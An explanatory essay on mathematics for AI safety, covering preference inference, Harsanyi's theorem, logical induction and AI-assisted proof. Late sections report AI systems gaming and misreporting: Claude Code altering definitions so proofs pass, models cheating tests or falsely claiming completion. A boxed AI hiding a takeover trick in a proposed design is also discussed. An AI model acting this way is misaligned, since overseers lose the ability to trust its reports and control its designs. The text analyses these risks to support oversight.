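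We might infer somebody's preferences from how they decide. Suppose Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. The same call could result from either calculation. To tell which one she made, we would need to know which part of the calculation represents the cards and which represents the opponent. Nobody knows how to identify such parts in a human brain in general.

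A more common approach is to assume that people are rational apart from some random variation. Even then, behaviour in one setting only partly determines a person's goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this limit as a theorem. For example, suppose the motorway gets a driver to work early on 80% of days and the back road on 30%. A driver who gets one point of satisfaction from arriving early will act exactly like one who doesn't care about the time but gets 0.8 points from driving on the motorway and 0.3 from the back road.

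If roadworks cut the motorway's chance of an early arrival to 10%, the first driver would switch and the second wouldn't, which would tell them apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes a general theorem of this kind. If a rational agent acts in two settings where actions have sufficiently different consequences, its behaviour determines its goal up to a constant. Behaviour is also enough to determine the goal if the value of one option is known in every situation. But if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated goal can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

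These assumptions can be good enough to be useful. Rawat and Rust report that researchers estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Most drivers are competent at getting to work, and a wrong guess delays them by a few minutes. Neither is true of choosing a pension or a medical treatment. The roadworks test also can't rule out the perverse chooser, because a driver who hates arriving early but always takes the road they like least would switch roads when the ordinary driver did.

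Researchers can instead assume that a person has one of a few specified biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who learns by trying options and an AI that sees only which options the user picks. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers all the good meals correctly but remembers one bad meal in five as good. The diner then comes to believe that 60% of the meals are good. If the diner misremembers every restaurant's meals this way, their choices follow the same pattern as those of an accurate diner in a town with better restaurants. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell the two diners apart better than guessing.

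Confirmation bias is easier to expose if the AI can interfere. A diner with this bias discounts bad meals more heavily the more they already trust the restaurant. If the AI arranges a long enough run of bad meals, an accurate diner will leave, and a biased one who was confident enough at the start will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of bad meals. The test doesn't work for every bias. A diner who remembers some good meals as bad, but bad meals correctly, would react to the run just as an accurate diner does.

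This is progress, but on a narrower question. The AI only has to distinguish between two kinds of diner, both of whom want good meals. Users might also object to an AI that spoils their dinners to learn about them.

### When the goal is known

Tennis players who are serving want to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe a study that took this goal as given and, with some further assumptions, inferred from professional servers' choices what they believe about their chances of winning with each kind of serve.

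Suppose a doctor who wants to cure patients chooses between two drugs. Drug A cures a fraction *a* of bacterial infections and no viral ones, and drug B cures a fraction *b* of viral infections and no bacterial ones. We tell the doctor that a patient's infection is bacterial with probability α, and vary α. A doctor who chooses optimally switches drugs when α*a* = (1 − α)*b*. If the switch comes at α = 1/4, then *a* = 3*b*, so the doctor's choices imply that A is three times as effective against bacterial infections as B is against viral ones. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a much more general result of this kind.

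The theorem's proof repeats this trick with many different changes to the environment. If an agent is told of each change and always chooses optimally, its choices determine which of the variables affecting its goal cause which, and with what probabilities. If its choices fall slightly short of optimal, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, and the exceptions are cases where effects cancel exactly. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent can cope with a very wide range of changes, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines its score.

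Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the last condition and consider agents that carry out instructions with many steps. Suppose an agent completes chains of up to 101 subgoals at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to some result, an observer can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from the agent's choices. But an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the proof's assumption that the agent can see the whole state of its environment.

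Someone who knows an agent's goal and environment can work out its best behaviour, and someone who knows a competent agent's behaviour and either its goal or its environment can often work out the other. This second inference depends largely on the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues note that older theorems might assign a goal and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, although such an agent needn't know anything about the world.

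For AI safety, these theorems are more useful for finding out what an AI system knows than what its users want. Developers can give an agent a goal and measure how often it succeeds, but nobody can be sure that a person has adopted a goal they were given. The theorems also don't show how the agent stores its knowledge, or whether it uses that knowledge to plan.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if an AI knew what each person wanted, it would still need a way to deal with disagreements. Arrow's theorem rules out many methods that use only people's rankings, but expected utility also reflects how strongly people feel, at least as shown by the gambles they would accept. In 1955 Harsanyi used expected utility to prove a theorem about combining preferences.

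Suppose that n people each satisfy the four axioms, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ. A planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of society also satisfies them, with utility function W, and everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too. Then

`W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b`

for some fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b. If the planner also prefers any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights a₁ to aₙ can all be positive.

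The proof starts from the planner's indifference between any two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. The planner's utility, W, can therefore depend only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities from the two outcomes, and the planner's is the average of W for the two. So applying W to the averaged utilities must give the average of the two values of W. A function that always has this property must be a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

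This resembles utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Ann's utility function multiplied by ten describes the same preferences, and her weight then falls to a tenth of what it was. Saying that Ann and Ben count equally requires comparing their utilities, which the four axioms don't do.

The planner's premises are also open to doubt. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to society. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and giving it to either of them would be equally good. By independence, tossing a coin is as good as giving the kidney to Ann, but many people think the coin is fairer.

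The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem in the 1970s, which John Weymark developed in 1991. They argued that u represents a person's choices between lotteries and needn't measure well-being. Suppose that we can measure well-being in points, and that each person maximises the average square root of their own points. Such a person would take 36 points for certain over an even chance of 100 or 0. Now compare two policies, giving Ann and Ben equal weight:

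| | Ann's points | Ben's points | Total points | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

Harsanyi's planner chooses policy 2, but a utilitarian chooses policy 1. Sen and Weymark concluded that the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism unless somebody shows that u measures well-being.

Harsanyi's defenders question whether there are any such points. Hilary Greaves argued in 2017 that "amount of well-being" has no exact meaning until someone defines it, and that u is as good a candidate as any. If she is right, adding up utilities is as close to utilitarianism as one can coherently get. This reply is strong against people who use the points only to make the objection, but weaker against anyone who has a separate reason for saying that one gain in well-being is twice as large as another, for instance because a pain lasts twice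 as long.

Even if Sen is right, the theorem shows something that was far from obvious before 1955. In the example, Harsanyi's planner favours equality between people exactly as much as each of them favours safety in their own life. Anyone who wants the planner to favour equality more than that has to give up one of the premises, perhaps the one that Diamond attacked.

### What a proof can do in moral philosophy

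Some proofs show that premises that seem reasonable lead to a conclusion many people reject. In an argument based on one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, 100 people have 10 points of well-being each, and any life above zero is worth living. Adding 900 people with 1 point each harms nobody, so the new world seems at least as good. Giving all 1,000 people 2 points each instead raises the total from 1,900 to 2,000 and makes everybody equal, so this seems better still. It follows that 1,000 people with 2 points are better than 100 people with 10. By repeating these steps, we can reach a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to call that an improvement too. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved that every theory about the value of populations must violate at least one of a short list of plausible conditions.

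These results are progress in moral philosophy because they show that certain combinations of beliefs are inconsistent, which gives people who hold them a reason to reconsider. A strong prover could search for similar conflicts in any precisely stated set of principles, including those a company gives its AI.

But, as with Arrow's theorem, the proof doesn't determine which belief to give up. Some philosophers accept the conclusion of Parfit's argument, some deny that adding happy people leaves the world at least as good, and some deny that "better than" is transitive. Similarly, we can trust the premises of Harsanyi's theorem and conclude that we should add up utilities, or we can reject one of those premises because we would toss a coin for the kidney.

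## Who writes the statements: AI and the choice of definitions and theorems

Arrow and Harsanyi had to choose their conditions before they had a theorem to prove. Bob, the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the proof-only AI, assumes that people will always have to make such choices. His own field, agent foundations, has a good example of how much the choice can matter.

### Logical induction

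Arithmetic determines whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, but nobody has the computing power to find out, so a sensible person would put the probability at about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows from the axioms and 0 to everything that contradicts them. It describes a reasoner who already knows every theorem, and researchers at MIRI wanted to describe how someone who doesn't can reason well.

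*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made the question exact by treating a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems, and computer programs called traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The definition is:

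`LogicalInductor P ↔ ∀ T, Efficient T → ¬ Exploits T P`

P is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader T exploits its prices. T is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than a fixed power of n. T exploits the prices if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

This one condition has many consequences. Suppose P keeps pricing a sentence at 60p and its negation at 50p. A trader can sell one of each for £1.10 and will owe exactly £1, whichever is true, so it gains 10p every time. The two prices must therefore add up to £1 in the long run. If a price swung between 40p and 60p for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high, so every price must settle down. And if P charged 15p for "this digit is a 7" on digit after digit of π, a trader could sell the shares, pay out on about one in ten and keep 5p a share on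 average. Prices must therefore approach 10p, as long as no quick calculation predicts the digits better than chance. (The real proofs take more care, because a trader that keeps buying could run up unlimited losses.)

This condition is demanding, but the main theorem shows that a computer program can meet it. The program sets each day's prices so that the traders, taken together, have nothing to gain. This works only if traders change their orders gradually. A trader that buys below 50p and sells otherwise trades at every price, but one that moves smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. The definition therefore excludes traders that switch abruptly.

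*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls it a partial solution. The guarantees concern the long run, so they don't ensure that a given price is sensible by a given day, and the program is far too slow to use. Still, the work gave the field an exact account of uncertainty about mathematics. Levine suggests that an agent could use the idea to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate, whereas FairBot can only find a proof or fail to find one. A strong prover could have looked for the existence proof, but only after somebody had written the definition.

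### Impossible suppositions

The related question of what would happen if a program acted differently still has no agreed definition. A program deciding whether to cooperate needs to consider what would happen if it cooperated and what would happen if it defected. But what a program does is a mathematical fact, so at least one of these suppositions contradicts arithmetic. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, which is why one of the programs Critch studied defected against every opponent.

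Suppose, for example, that 7 were even. Then 14 would be twice an even number, and so divisible by 4. But 14 is 12 + 2, so dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. We have to give up one of these facts to keep the supposition, and arithmetic doesn't determine which.

Levine sets out the standard answer for physical events. To work out what would happen if there were smoke, we replace whatever normally produces the smoke and leave every other mechanism alone. Smoke from a smoke machine therefore doesn't imply a fire. Arithmetic has no separate mechanisms to leave alone, so this method can't handle the supposition that 7 is even. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion of what mathematicians could do about AI risk, argues that even listing the properties such suppositions should have requires philosophical progress. That seems right, and it would also make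 an AI's proposed definition hard to judge. It is obvious that a reasoner's probabilities shouldn't swing for ever, but we have no similar test for what should follow if 7 were even.

### Two hundred pages in a night

Levine's project shows how much AI can already do in writing statements. While preparing a survey for mathematicians, Levine had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers on AI safety and summarise their results and techniques. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly important for safety.

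The problems that passed were the first in a public collection called Math for AI Safety, or MAIS. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine describes the released material as more than 100 pages in eight research agendas, so the audit may have removed up to half of what Fable wrote. The survey presents eight problems, including the corridor with the coin and how long the proofs in Löb's theorem have to be.

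Another of the eight is about how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles. Five concepts fit in a plane as the corners of a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbours are active at once, the measured value of the first is 1.31 instead of 1, because the second contributes cos 72°, or about 0.31. The problem is to find how much accuracy a network must lose to keep this interference below a chosen level. A suggested first step is to prove or refute that penalising the average squared interference during training also reduces the worst case.

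That is exact enough for a prover to start on. But other researchers had already defined the interference, and Langosco and colleagues had already moved the coin. Most of the eight problems turn a question people were asking informally into one with a definite answer. This work is useful, and much of it is the kind Bob said took up MIRI's time, but it is easier than inventing something like the trading condition.

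In one problem, part of the task is to choose the definition. Watanabe's learning coefficient measures how quickly the region of nearly perfect parameter settings shrinks as the permitted loss, ε, falls. This doesn't work at a saddle point, such as the centre of a² − b², because half of the surrounding square has a loss below zero, so the region where the loss is at most ε never shrinks to nothing. The survey suggests counting only settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For a² − b², the area of that region is roughly proportional to ε log(1/ε), which gives a coefficient of 1, the same as for a bowl with two parameters. The calculation is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether this is the right quantity, which depends on whether it helps explain how networks learn.

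The survey reports only one solution as of 13 September, a repair to Critch's theorem that came out of Sol's audit. Duclaux and colleagues have since solved part of the Löb problem in their November work on FairBot. Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and gives verdicts on proposed solutions to MAIS problems. A proof checker can do the hardest part of reaching a verdict for most of the problems, but somebody would also have to judge the definition for the saddle problem.

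### A theorem that waited for a proof

A better test of Bob's account comes from a theorem that people in his field wanted but couldn't prove. John Wentworth and David Lorell study what they call *natural latents*. For example, either of two sentences from different French newspapers is enough to identify the language, and once you know the language, reading one doesn't help you much in predicting the other. The language is therefore a natural latent of the two sentences. Wentworth and Lorell hope to show that a person and an AI that make the same predictions must share concepts of this kind, or at least be able to translate them.

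In practice, variables meet these two conditions only approximately, and some include randomness of their own. The conjecture is that whenever a variable with added randomness comes close to meeting them, one without it also comes close, with a total error at most C times as large, where C is the same for every pair of observations. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this with C = 9, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake.

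About a year later, after a month of work with several AI models, Lorell had a Lean proof with C = 1771. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and an independent tool confirmed that the new proof also established that version. Other people, again with AI, soon reduced C to 698, 517, 96 and then less than 7. A separate computer-assisted proof showed that C must be greater than 2, although Lorell's tests had suggested a value of about 1.84.

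AI also helped to decide what to prove. One researcher wanted a stronger theorem, in which the variable without randomness must account for at least as much of the connection between the observations as the original did. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a coin toss and Y a mostly reliable report of it. A variable with randomness can reveal X 1% of the time and stay blank otherwise, which removes 1% of the connection and has 1% of the error of always revealing X. A variable without randomness must either remove none of the connection or have at least the full error, which is 100 times as large. The ratio grows as the percentage shrinks, reaching 1,000 at 0.1%, so no fixed C works.

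Claude then proposed a different strengthening that avoids the problem. The researcher accepted Claude's counterexample to the conjecture but preferred a third version because it seemed cleaner, so a person still decided which theorem was worth having.

### How good was Bob's estimate?

Bob claimed that MIRI's researchers never spent more than about a week with an exact statement they couldn't settle. The questions about FairBot already counted against this claim. The natural-latents theorem is stronger evidence from the wider field, because people wanted it and it stayed open for about a year after the first proof failed.

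He concluded that his own field would have gained "maybe a week or a month". That conclusion doesn't depend on the seven days and holds up better. One person who had used a lot of AI computing on natural latents said the theorem wasn't particularly important to the wider research programme. Two FairBots cooperate in the repaired theorem, as they did in the original.

Other fields have gained much more, as Bob predicted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers that made substantial use of AI and counted 717 named open problems in them, of which only 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems that researchers expected public models to fail. GPT-6 Astra failed all of them, with two hours for each problem. OpenAI's internal system then proposed solutions to 21, and the researchers accepted 10 as genuine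 solutions to the problems they had set.

Even in these fields, people had to do some work on the statements. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a public list. Choosing which question to ask matters too. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major problems, people tried some of them on models that were already available. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two of these models could solve at least one of the problems once someone asked.

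A few months seems a fairer guess than a week for how far the box would have advanced agent foundations. It would have exposed published errors years earlier. With proofs so easy to get, researchers would probably also have written down more conjectures, as happened in Levine's project as soon as AI made that easy. But the box wouldn't have supplied the trading condition or a definition of impossible suppositions.

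### Resolution's bet

Resolution, the nonprofit that hopes to give asymptotic guarantees for debate, is betting that AI can take over much more of this work. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, though $52 million of that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and want AI to do a large share of the research.

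The founders argue that theory makes automated research easier to check. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 training methods, of which 10 are any good. If experiments catch 95% of the bad ones, about 50 bad methods get through along with the 10 good ones. If requiring proofs independently catches 95% of those bad methods, only two or three remain. The founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. They accept that their proofs will be about simplified models of training, so even a formal proof will leave some things to test by experiment.

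The arithmetic holds only if the experiments and the proof fail independently. If a bad method passes the experiments because everybody misunderstands how networks learn, it will also pass a proof based on the same misunderstanding.

Resolution's founders don't expect proofs to replace judgement, because research also requires knowing which theorems to prove. They write that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". They say AI isn't yet as good at these choices as the best human researchers, and they plan to record experts' choices so that models can learn from them. They wrote this before the famous proofs of autumn 2026, but those proofs don't refute their claim, because people had supplied the statements.

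### Definitions that make the proof easier

AI systems already write wrong definitions that proof checkers don't catch. A mathematician seeking research funding on Manifund reports that Claude Code occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. For example, an AI that couldn't prove that two copies of FairBot cooperate might redefine FairBot as a program that always cooperates. The file would still contain a theorem called "FairBot cooperates with itself", and Lean would accept the proof.

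To fix this, the mathematician proposes that people write the definitions and statements, while AI mostly writes the proofs. A separate tool then compares the theorem in the AI's file with the one in the human's file, as happened with the Riemann proof. The human's file would also include small test theorems to check the definitions. For example, a test that FairBot defects against a program that always defects would expose the false FairBot. The project asked for between $7,000 and $30,000. Its proposal acknowledges that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs.

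*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case against relying on AI to choose definitions and theorems. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Irving, later helped found Resolution. They call a task *crisp* if success is easy to verify, as with proving a theorem, and *fuzzy* if experts may disagree about whether the result is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically biased, such as deciding which research directions to pursue, and choosing theorems is a task of that kind.

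Even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming might name the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to that model that it is being tested. Once AI systems write the measures of success as well as trying to improve results on them, a flaw in one measure affects all the research that uses it.

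The mistakes can also be connected. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers of very powerful AI may not have that opportunity, because they would discover the mistake by deploying a dangerous system.

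The argument is more convincing than its numbers, which measure how models behave when they can't succeed, not how well they choose research questions. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The results are still relevant to altered definitions, because an AI that has to prove a false theorem can finish only by changing the statement. To measure judgement more directly, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes from a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, and comparing its next steps with a human researcher's.

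### When the box suggests the theorem

In the dialogue, Alice suggests addressing the shortage of theorems by letting the boxed AI propose them. It might show people the outline of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and trust them. Bob objects that this gives the boxed AI "a rich output channel". If it were hostile, it could hide a trick in the outline that would let it take over once people built the agent.

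The original box could output only one bit, 0 or 1. A choice from 1,000 statements carries about 10 bits, and a page of 2,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols can carry about 13,000.

Pascal's Mugging, one of the tricks Bob mentions, shows that a true theorem can help to hide a fault. Suppose the box proposes an agent and proves the good-sounding property that it always chooses the action with the highest expected value. If a stranger promises the agent a trillion points for its help, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the promise is honest, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 points. Anyone willing to make large enough promises can control the agent, including a hostile AI that knows about the weakness.

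People could try to protect themselves by reading every statement before acting on it, since statements are usually much shorter than proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to know what OpenAI's ten results establish can read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. This is a good defence against an altered definition if the reader also looks up the definitions the statements use.

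This kind of review is a weaker defence against a bad idea. Armstrong's correction for the shutdown button fits on one line, but Soares and colleagues took five years to publish an analysis showing that the agent might build an arm to press its own button. Critch's theorem was also short, and a journal published it with an error in its condition. Armstrong and Critch were trying to help their readers, whereas a hostile system would choose a flaw that reviewers were likely to miss. The Manifund proposal includes a possible experiment on how well people spot deliberately misleading formal statements, with and without AI. Its results would be worth having before anyone relies on this kind of review.

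Reviewers could also use a proof-only box to test the suggestions of a less restricted AI. For the agent above, they could ask for a proof or refutation of the statement that nobody can control it by promises alone. They could trust a checked refutation even if a hostile system had found it. But somebody has to think of asking about promises. Reviewers are best able to think of such questions when they know beforehand what conditions a good definition must satisfy, as they do for a sorting program and largely do for a reasoner's probabilities.

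Such questions don't reveal what the AI left out. A system that suggests only true and useful theorems could still steer research by never mentioning the most promising designs. Asking models from several companies would help, as when Levine had OpenAI's model check the work of Anthropic's, although Bowkis and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. It is also safer to use an AI's theorems to look for faults in a design that people already understand than to build a new design because an AI proposed it. A misleading suggestion about an existing design mostly wastes time, unless people abandon a good design because of it, whereas one used to build a new design could become part of the next AI system.
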